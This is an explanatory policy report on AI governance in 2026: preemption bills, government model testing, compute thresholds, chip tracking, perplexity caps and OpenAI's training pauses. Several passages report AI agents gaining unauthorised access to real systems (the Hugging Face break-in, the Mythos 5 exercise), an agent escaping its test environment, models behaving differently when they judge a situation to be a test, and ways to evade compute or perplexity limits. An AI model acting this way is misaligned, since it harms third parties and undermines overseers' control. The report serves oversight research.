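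The July clause was narrower in subject and would have barred new state requirements on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It was still aimed at the most relevant laws, which the official summary names as those of California, New York and Illinois. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the clause and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

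Obernolte and Trahan are right that one state's rules can affect users across the country. This is a good reason for a federal law, but overriding the states before the federal government has comparable powers would leave companies with fewer binding rules than they have now. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar view in a commentary on the June draft, calling it the best federal attempt so far but opposing its passage without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

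Preemption now also affects whether a state could restrain training. On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations that included safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the compute large developers use to build more capable systems. The bill would also require these developers to report each month how they divide their computing between research, reducing risks and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

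The three-year preemption in the June draft would probably have overridden Becker's cap, because the cap regulates model development directly. The July clause might have blocked the monthly reports but not the cap, since a limit on compute is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit. If California enacted a cap, developers would surely ask a court whether one state may restrict a nationally important industry, and they might move their training elsewhere in the meantime.

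Democrats take control of Congress in January. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and Kill Switch Acts will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and can issue subpoenas to AI companies. Broad preemption will probably be harder to pass, since most sponsors of the bills that preserve stronger state laws are Democrats.

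President Trump, who has spoken against controls on AI, can veto any bill Congress passes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors will need many more Republicans than the one who backs the SAFE AI Act. Large bipartisan majorities are still possible. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for internet platforms, and a Congress with a Republican Senate overrode him within ten days.

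## Whether governments can know enough to act in time

A power to block a dangerous model is useful only if officials learn in time that the model is dangerous. Pessimists doubt that they will, because the companies know much more than the state. Officials may not know that a model exists, may be unable to find out what it can do, and may lack the staff to judge what they learn. These problems need different remedies. More money would pay for staff, for example, but it would not make a company reveal that a model exists.

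### Models that officials have not heard of

A developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) write that frontier laboratories increasingly understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. They had in mind Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The federal government got access by negotiating with the company.

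This is the easiest of the three problems to solve by law, because a government doesn't need to understand a model to make a company declare it. The EU already requires such declarations. The United States collected similar reports in 2024, but President Trump later revoked the order that required them. A dishonest company could fail to declare a model, and catching it would depend partly on monitoring chips. But American officials currently know less than they could mainly because their government stopped requiring reports.

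Ball and Frazier argue that no part of the Defense Production Act clearly lets the US government force a company to hand over a model for vetting, and they doubt courts would accept the other emergency laws as a basis for doing so. They recommend voluntary testing for two or three weeks before release, which companies would accept partly to avoid blame for a later cyberattack.

### How governments get access

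The US government tests AI models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily giving CAISI access to their models, as Perez notes. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

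On 2 June 2026 Trump added a second arrangement. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

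The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, but it preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take Fable offline.

The order has obvious gaps as a source of information. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The 30 days come before a release to partners, but by then the developer may have used the model internally for months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

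The White House finalised the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the rest secret is less clear, and while it remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is checking the models that matter.

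"Voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. After the Fable order, OpenAI let officials approve early customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Britain has no comparable leverage. In April its AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for testing. But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on 1 September, even though similar American organisations got access. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic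 model.

Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). That policy may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, although the earlier report attributes the decision to Anthropic. The stated aim was to secure American systems first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026, citing the Telegraph).

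So one of the world's best-equipped state testers lost access and regained it within six weeks, without any change in its competence or legal powers. British law gives the institute no right to see a model. The European Commission has that right for models on the EU market, which suggests that Britain could pass a similar law. A company might respond, though, by not selling in Britain.

### What testing can and cannot reveal

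Outside testers can learn a lot quickly when they have access to a model. The British institute published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report.

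Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one. If testers fail to get a model to break into a network, the model may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it too little computing time. The institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. So if an underfunded tester finds no dangerous ability, a government can't treat that as proof that the model is safe.

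Models can also behave differently if they conclude that a situation is only a test. That summer the British institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

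The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of a real failure even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

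The episode shows that state testers can also cause harm and need containment as good as a laboratory's. It also shows that a finding can come after a model's release, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June and the incident happened in July.

### Money and staff

CAISI has a small budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, puts its latest allocation at $10 million. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million, and budget slides from NIST, its parent agency, show a plan to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Federal pay is capped at around $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. At that salary, $10 million would pay forty people and leave nothing for computing.

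The British institute has received £360 million (about $480 million) from the government. That seems to cover several years, but even spread over five, the annual amount would be nearly ten times CAISI's $10 million. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees, while UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff alone. Apart from senior leaders, employees earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

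Britain's experience is good evidence that a state can hire people able to judge frontier models without matching the companies' pay. But many of those people came from the companies and may go back. They also receive no information about how the leading models are trained, so even a skilled team can miss problems that arise during development.

The American shortage looks like a choice. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is about one five-thousandth of the value of the compute agreements that Anthropic alone reportedly made in eleven months. Even Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. But building expertise takes time even with more money, and federal hiring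 is slow. A government that waits for an emergency before recruiting will have to rely on the company's own engineers to explain what is happening.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Those engineers may not understand the emergency either. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented example of a developer learning late what its own models had done. The dates below come from Perez and from Rosenbacke and colleagues.

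| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic but did not understand its wider significance |
| July | An OpenAI audit established that significance. Hugging Face stopped an intrusion from an unknown source, which OpenAI traced to its own agents four days later |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation replaced the first account, which had described a single system going astray |
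| 21 September | A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its analysis |

OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still took about two months to understand the first signs. Anthropic also learned late. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

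These cases weaken the claim that companies know everything and governments nothing, but they don't improve the government's position. A legal deadline for reporting an incident starts only once the company recognises that the incident has happened. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but in May OpenAI would not have known it had one to report. OpenAI also needed two months to spot a pattern in network traffic, which is longer than the government's 30-day review, although testing a finished model is a different task.

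An official reading OpenAI's logs in May might also have missed the pattern. But an agency that collected reports from both developers and victims such as Hugging Face could connect events that neither understood alone.

### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators a permanent place at Anthropic, with the same access as an employee, so that problems could be discovered earlier. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators should then be able to see models before release and follow training as it happens, which a tester who receives a finished model cannot do.

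Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a good step but argue that it falls short of control. They distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, which today belong to different people. By their definition, someone has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and halt the action in time to change the outcome, and are held accountable if they fail to do so. An evaluator working inside the company can detect a problem and challenge a decision, but the company still decides whether to stop.

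Amodei cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank doesn't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to. An evaluator's concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would be able to stop a training run above a set amount of compute, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

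They would begin with a contract, because it needs no new law. But they concede that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, so a lasting arrangement needs a statute. They also want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If each new model arrives before the checks on the last one are finished, unanswered questions accumulate. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the remedy, though that interest doesn't affect their distinction between checking and stopping.

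That distinction matters less if evaluators can report to someone who has the authority. Amazon had no power to withdraw Fable in June, but the Commerce Department acted within about a day of Amazon's warning. An evaluator who can call the government may be almost as useful as one who can withdraw a model, provided the government has the legal power to act. An evaluator bound to secrecy by the company would be much less useful, even with excellent access.

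Since September the companies have made promises but given up little authority. In October Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The auditors that companies promised the White House will also have no public power to halt a model. The SAFE AI Act would give embedded evaluators a legal basis, but it is still a draft.

### Inspectors and auditors in other industries

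Defenders of regulation point out that governments have overseen banks, reactors and aircraft for decades without building any themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. American slaughterhouses cannot legally sell most meat without federal inspection, so a plant has to stop when its inspectors withdraw. In both cases the government has inspectors on site and an agency with the authority to act on what they find.

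The arrangement fails if the company controls the checking. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions, and Andersen approved accounts that hid the company's true condition. Within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, Congress created a board, funded by fees that companies must pay, to inspect auditors. American aviation regulators let Boeing check much of the 737 MAX itself, and 346 people died in two crashes.

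Regulation can fail even when the regulator is independent and well informed. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. In late 2001 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through a section of the reactor's steel lid while the agency's resident inspectors were at the plant.

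These precedents give the most reason to hope that officials can find out about models they have not heard of, because it would be hard to hide a major training run from an inspector with an employee's access. They also give fair reason to hope that governments can build expert staff, since regulators in each of these industries once knew much less than the companies. They offer less help with judging what a model can do, because a reactor inspector has decades of engineering standards to apply, and a reactor does not behave differently when it is being inspected, as a model might.

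That weakness affects some measures more than others. To block one dangerous model and allow the rest, officials have to predict what each will do. A general limit on training depends less on such predictions, because officials need to measure how much computing a developer uses rather than what the finished model can do. But they would have to find every training run above the limit.

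## What a pause would require and what chips and data centres make possible

To enforce a limit on training, officials have to find the chips used for it. The number depends on how strict the limit is and whether it applies to releasing models, training them or improving them quickly.

### Halting releases, halting training and capping the pace

Officials can easily check a halt to releases, such as the June order against Fable, by trying to use the product. But the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

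A halt to training is harder to check, because officials have to know what large groups of chips are being used for. But it prevents the dangerous model from being built, so nobody can steal it, leak it or use it inside the laboratory.

A cap on the pace of development could limit how much each new model improves on the last, or how soon it follows, but nobody has agreed on what to measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes of pacing that "no one knows what that means". Leicht still prefers it to a pause, because a country that halts may later have to resume from a worse position, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. The vagueness also suits the companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier developers had settled on "pacing", which it called the "more anodyne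 term", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work but neither was stopping.

### How a full pause would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed design for a halt to training. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the halt could last for decades. Barnett, a co-author, later adapted the design into the simpler version described earlier.

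The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and supervision, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

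Governments would then look for existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022 and has become a common unit for measuring computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

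If an H100 completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about five years to reach 10^24. A developer who stayed under the 16-chip rule would therefore have to link many small groups of chips to complete a banned run in any useful time. But the same 16 chips pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so the rule would do little to expose a developer who skipped the approval for a medium-sized run.

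Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still need to be tracked down even though new production will soon dwarf them, because the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, and even a small share of a huge total can be dangerous. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was holding some chips back.

New chips are easier to track because officials could follow each one from the factory and allow deliveries only to monitored sites. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have to be physically present at first, but tamper-resistant devices inside the chips might later do some of the checking, which would let owners use more of their chips with fewer visits.

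The agreement would also restrict research, so that better algorithms didn't undermine the compute limit. Governments would ban work on more capable general-purpose models and on anything that made cheating harder to detect, but would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for officials to interview them regularly. Inspectors would also confirm that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had been doing banned work.

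Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI, hurt the industry and give up the American lead. They also admit that a government could abuse a system that centralises computing and tracks researchers. They argue that the current path is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has much less reason to accept those losses and risks.

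The plan would also leave the data centres standing, so a state that quit the agreement could resume training quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a new attempt might take a decade or more, but people would also lose the existing models. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option and judged in November 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once.

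A single government could adopt most of these measures at home without foreign inspectors, though it would need the same chip inventory and monitored sites.

### Which tools already exist

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that a government might use to stop or restrict AI development, and rate how ready the technology is for each. They find no technical obstacle to 15 of them. Another 12 would take significant effort to implement, and the remaining eight have no working prototype. The table gives examples.

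| Task | Ready | Needs significant effort | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared sites | Chips that verify their own location |
| Controlling production | Spotting new factories; shutting factories down in a way others can confirm | Inspecting factories; restricting their equipment | Checking that new chips contain the required control devices |
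| Controlling use | Controls at the data centre, such as an off switch | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls inside the chips; monitoring by software |
| Limiting research | Keeping track of leading researchers | Defining the banned research; monitoring researchers' work | |

A government that had to pause AI development this month could shut down data centres with mostly existing tools, but it would find it harder to stop only the forbidden training, because most of the tools for that aren't ready. An inspector can easily confirm that a building has no power. It is much harder to confirm that a working data centre is answering customers' questions and not training a forbidden model. Barnett describes disconnecting the chips as a last resort if states cannot trust subtler checks, and notes that this would also end the economic benefits of the models people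 already use.

The ratings cover only technology. Barnett and colleagues rate espionage and the tracking of researchers as ready, for example, though both would meet serious legal and political resistance in a democracy. The ratings are also preliminary estimates, made in July 2025 by people who want governments to be able to halt AI. Barnett and colleagues still conclude that most plans for a halt depend on something that does not work yet, even though their aim might tempt them to exaggerate how feasible a halt is.

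### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days using H100s. Each chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so 4 × 10^14 is more realistic. At that rate, one chip completes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes.

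Newer chips reduce these figures. Nvidia's B200 has a little more than twice the H100's rated speed in the same format. The table assumes 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second and 2 kilowatts for each B200.

| Operations in 90 days | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 140 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 140,000 | 290 MW |

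A developer can get by with even fewer chips by using a less precise number format, which usually doubles a chip's speed. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the gain at 4.4 times for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. A developer can also use a third of the chips for three times as long, though few companies in a race would choose to.

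A training run of 10^27 operations is fairly easy to detect. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own arrangements with the electricity grid, and satellite images can show its construction. Nesov guesses that the training run Anthropic has postponed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Under the table's assumptions, the run would occupy more than 200,000 B200s.

A training run of 10^26 operations is harder to identify. Plenty of data centres use 30 or 45 megawatts for ordinary purposes, so officials can use power supply to narrow their search but not to confirm that a site is training AI. The chip purchase is more revealing. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 32,000 H100s would have cost about $1 billion, and a sale that large leaves records with the manufacturer, the banks and the builders.

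A strict limit on training compute requires a much more intrusive search than a loose one. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations, which a developer could reach with only a few hundred chips and less power than 400 homes use. Satellites would not detect a site that small, so officials would have to rely on sales records, informants and an almost complete register of chips.

The United States began such a register. President Biden's October 2023 order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. It applied to clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so it would not have covered the 32,000 H100s in the example. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but a future government could restore it with a lower threshold.

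New information from Anthropic suggests that a ban would need a threshold below 10^26 operations, the number in several American laws and bills. backslashN pointed out on 5 December that the company had just revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer, even counting the training after the initial stage. A ban at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of them.

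backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov was less worried, noting that the statement is consistent with Fable and Mythos having used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Both points are fair. If the most worrying models still take more than 10^26 operations, officials can still find the sites that train them, but with a smaller margin than people assumed a month ago.

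### Chip supply and export controls

The supply of AI chips is highly concentrated, which would help a regulator. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Chinese factories also make AI chips, but fewer and less advanced ones. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance.

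The US government can restrict this supply without owning it, because American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has changed the cut-off several times since. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the department began reviewing such sales case by case.

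These export controls aim to slow China, so they don't restrict a developer in California. They matter for a pause because each licence creates a record of the buyer, but smuggling makes it hard to keep those records complete. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against smugglers who had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices, more than ten times the number needed for a training run of 10^24 operations.

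Checks on a chip's location could help. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted server within a few thousandths of a second must be within a certain distance of it. Senators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Nvidia said that December that it had built software for this purpose, but installation would be optional, and smugglers will not install it. Scher and colleagues write that owners may be able to avoid any such remote check by never updating the chip's built-in software. Location checks can therefore confirm the reports of honest owners, but inspectors would still have to find chips whose owners evade the checks.

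A government could also restrict chip factories instead of data centres. Barnett and colleagues propose a moratorium on making new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify because advanced factories are few, huge and fragile. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They argue that stopping that growth might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if nobody controlled the existing chips.

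That estimate now looks optimistic. A moratorium leaves every existing chip in use, and if most of Anthropic's recent models took less than 10^26 operations to train, the leading companies already own enough chips to train many more like them. Such a moratorium would do little to stop a training run that starts next month, but it would do more to prevent the much larger runs planned for the coming years.

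### New York's data-centre moratorium

In 2026, New York used ordinary powers over construction to impose a moratorium on data centres above 50 megawatts, the kind of building that frontier training needs. The moratorium is a useful test of what a government can achieve by controlling buildings. It would be unfair to judge it as a failed AI pause, because moratoria of this kind usually respond to worries about electricity bills, water and land.

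It stops new large sites within the state, but it does not switch off data centres already running or restrict what their owners do with the chips inside. A company can also build just under the limit. By the figures above, a 50-megawatt site full of H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about 81 days, and one full of B200s in about 52. Replacing old chips with new ones would therefore increase a site's training capacity without using more electricity.

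Developers can also avoid a state's limit by building elsewhere. Frontier companies already train models in several states, and a site in Texas suits them as well as a site outside Buffalo. If many states adopted similar limits, companies would run short of places with enough electricity, and some would look abroad. A federal limit would apply in every state, but companies could still build overseas unless it also controlled where American companies could send or rent their chips.

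A moratorium on new data centres is therefore a workable way to slow the growth of computing power over several years. It cannot pause training, because companies can keep using the chips they have already installed. But it undermines the claim that governments have lost the physical means to refuse AI companies anything, since a company cannot hide a large data centre from a planning office.

### The dispute over what to measure

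Compute is the easiest quantity to limit by law, because a regulator can apply the limit before training starts and check it by counting chips and hours. Capability tests measure what people fear more directly, but most are run after the model exists. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, perplexity.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. To measure perplexity, engineers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the pretraining loss is −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a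 perplexity of 2.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques engineers apply to models mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, perplexity measures that underlying intelligence. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, which are summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

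Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

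Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure to limit. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train gets a better model from the same number of operations. A limit on operations would not capture that improvement, whereas a limit on perplexity would if the improvement came in pretraining. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this argument in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Engineers can also follow the loss during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit.

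The main problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

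OpenAI's figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit on pretraining set at GPT-4's level in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into fragments in that time and tested them on a small amount of text.

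Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and welcomes shared measures, but emphasises that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

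Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which does contain the letter, so its poor perplexity score would look reassuring. A regulator would have to design the test knowing that a cap gives companies a reason to seek bad scores instead of the good ones they normally want.

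Companies are also difficult to compare because the score depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. A regulator could partly solve this by using the same secret text for everyone and calculating the loss per character. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, worse than other pacing proposals, and useful as one component among several.

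Compute remains a better basis for a pause than perplexity, because inspectors can check it from the hardware, even when they distrust the developer. Perplexity would be more useful for pacing development among companies that already let outsiders see their training. Even then, a regulator would also need to limit reinforcement learning, or the companies would shift their effort to it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

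OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework, which required it to pause development at that point. The rule therefore led to an actual pause, but OpenAI had written it and, as Axios noted, was already rewriting the framework.

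The August pause was partial. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs went ahead so engineers could test the safeguards. OpenAI also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet. It allowed some of that work to resume under tighter controls, but much involving Astra had to wait.

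The company then expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes automatic classifiers that check a model's activity with every fragment of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and the responsible teams are expected to pause the work if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

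The next stop went further, with OpenAI pausing training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an AI agent had escaped from its test environment. Constantin reports that the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

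These episodes show that a developer can technically stop frontier training and start it again. Engineers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so a stop need not waste the earlier work. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost time. OpenAI could evidently withstand these for a few weeks, since its GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in November, but nobody has shown that a company could do so for a year.

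OpenAI chose the dates of its August pause, decided what to stop and checked its own compliance. A government could order a company to use the same halt system, and could probably confirm from electricity use that a large site was idle. But the system only stops jobs that OpenAI's staff tell it to stop, so a government facing an unwilling company would need inspectors with access to the controls. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and that it did not need to slow down.

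## How the ability to enforce a pause could be lost

A government that wants to stop frontier training today has some advantages that may not last. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centers, and the most capable models still take a lot of computing power to train. In *The Closing Window*, a 2026 workshop paper, Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should.

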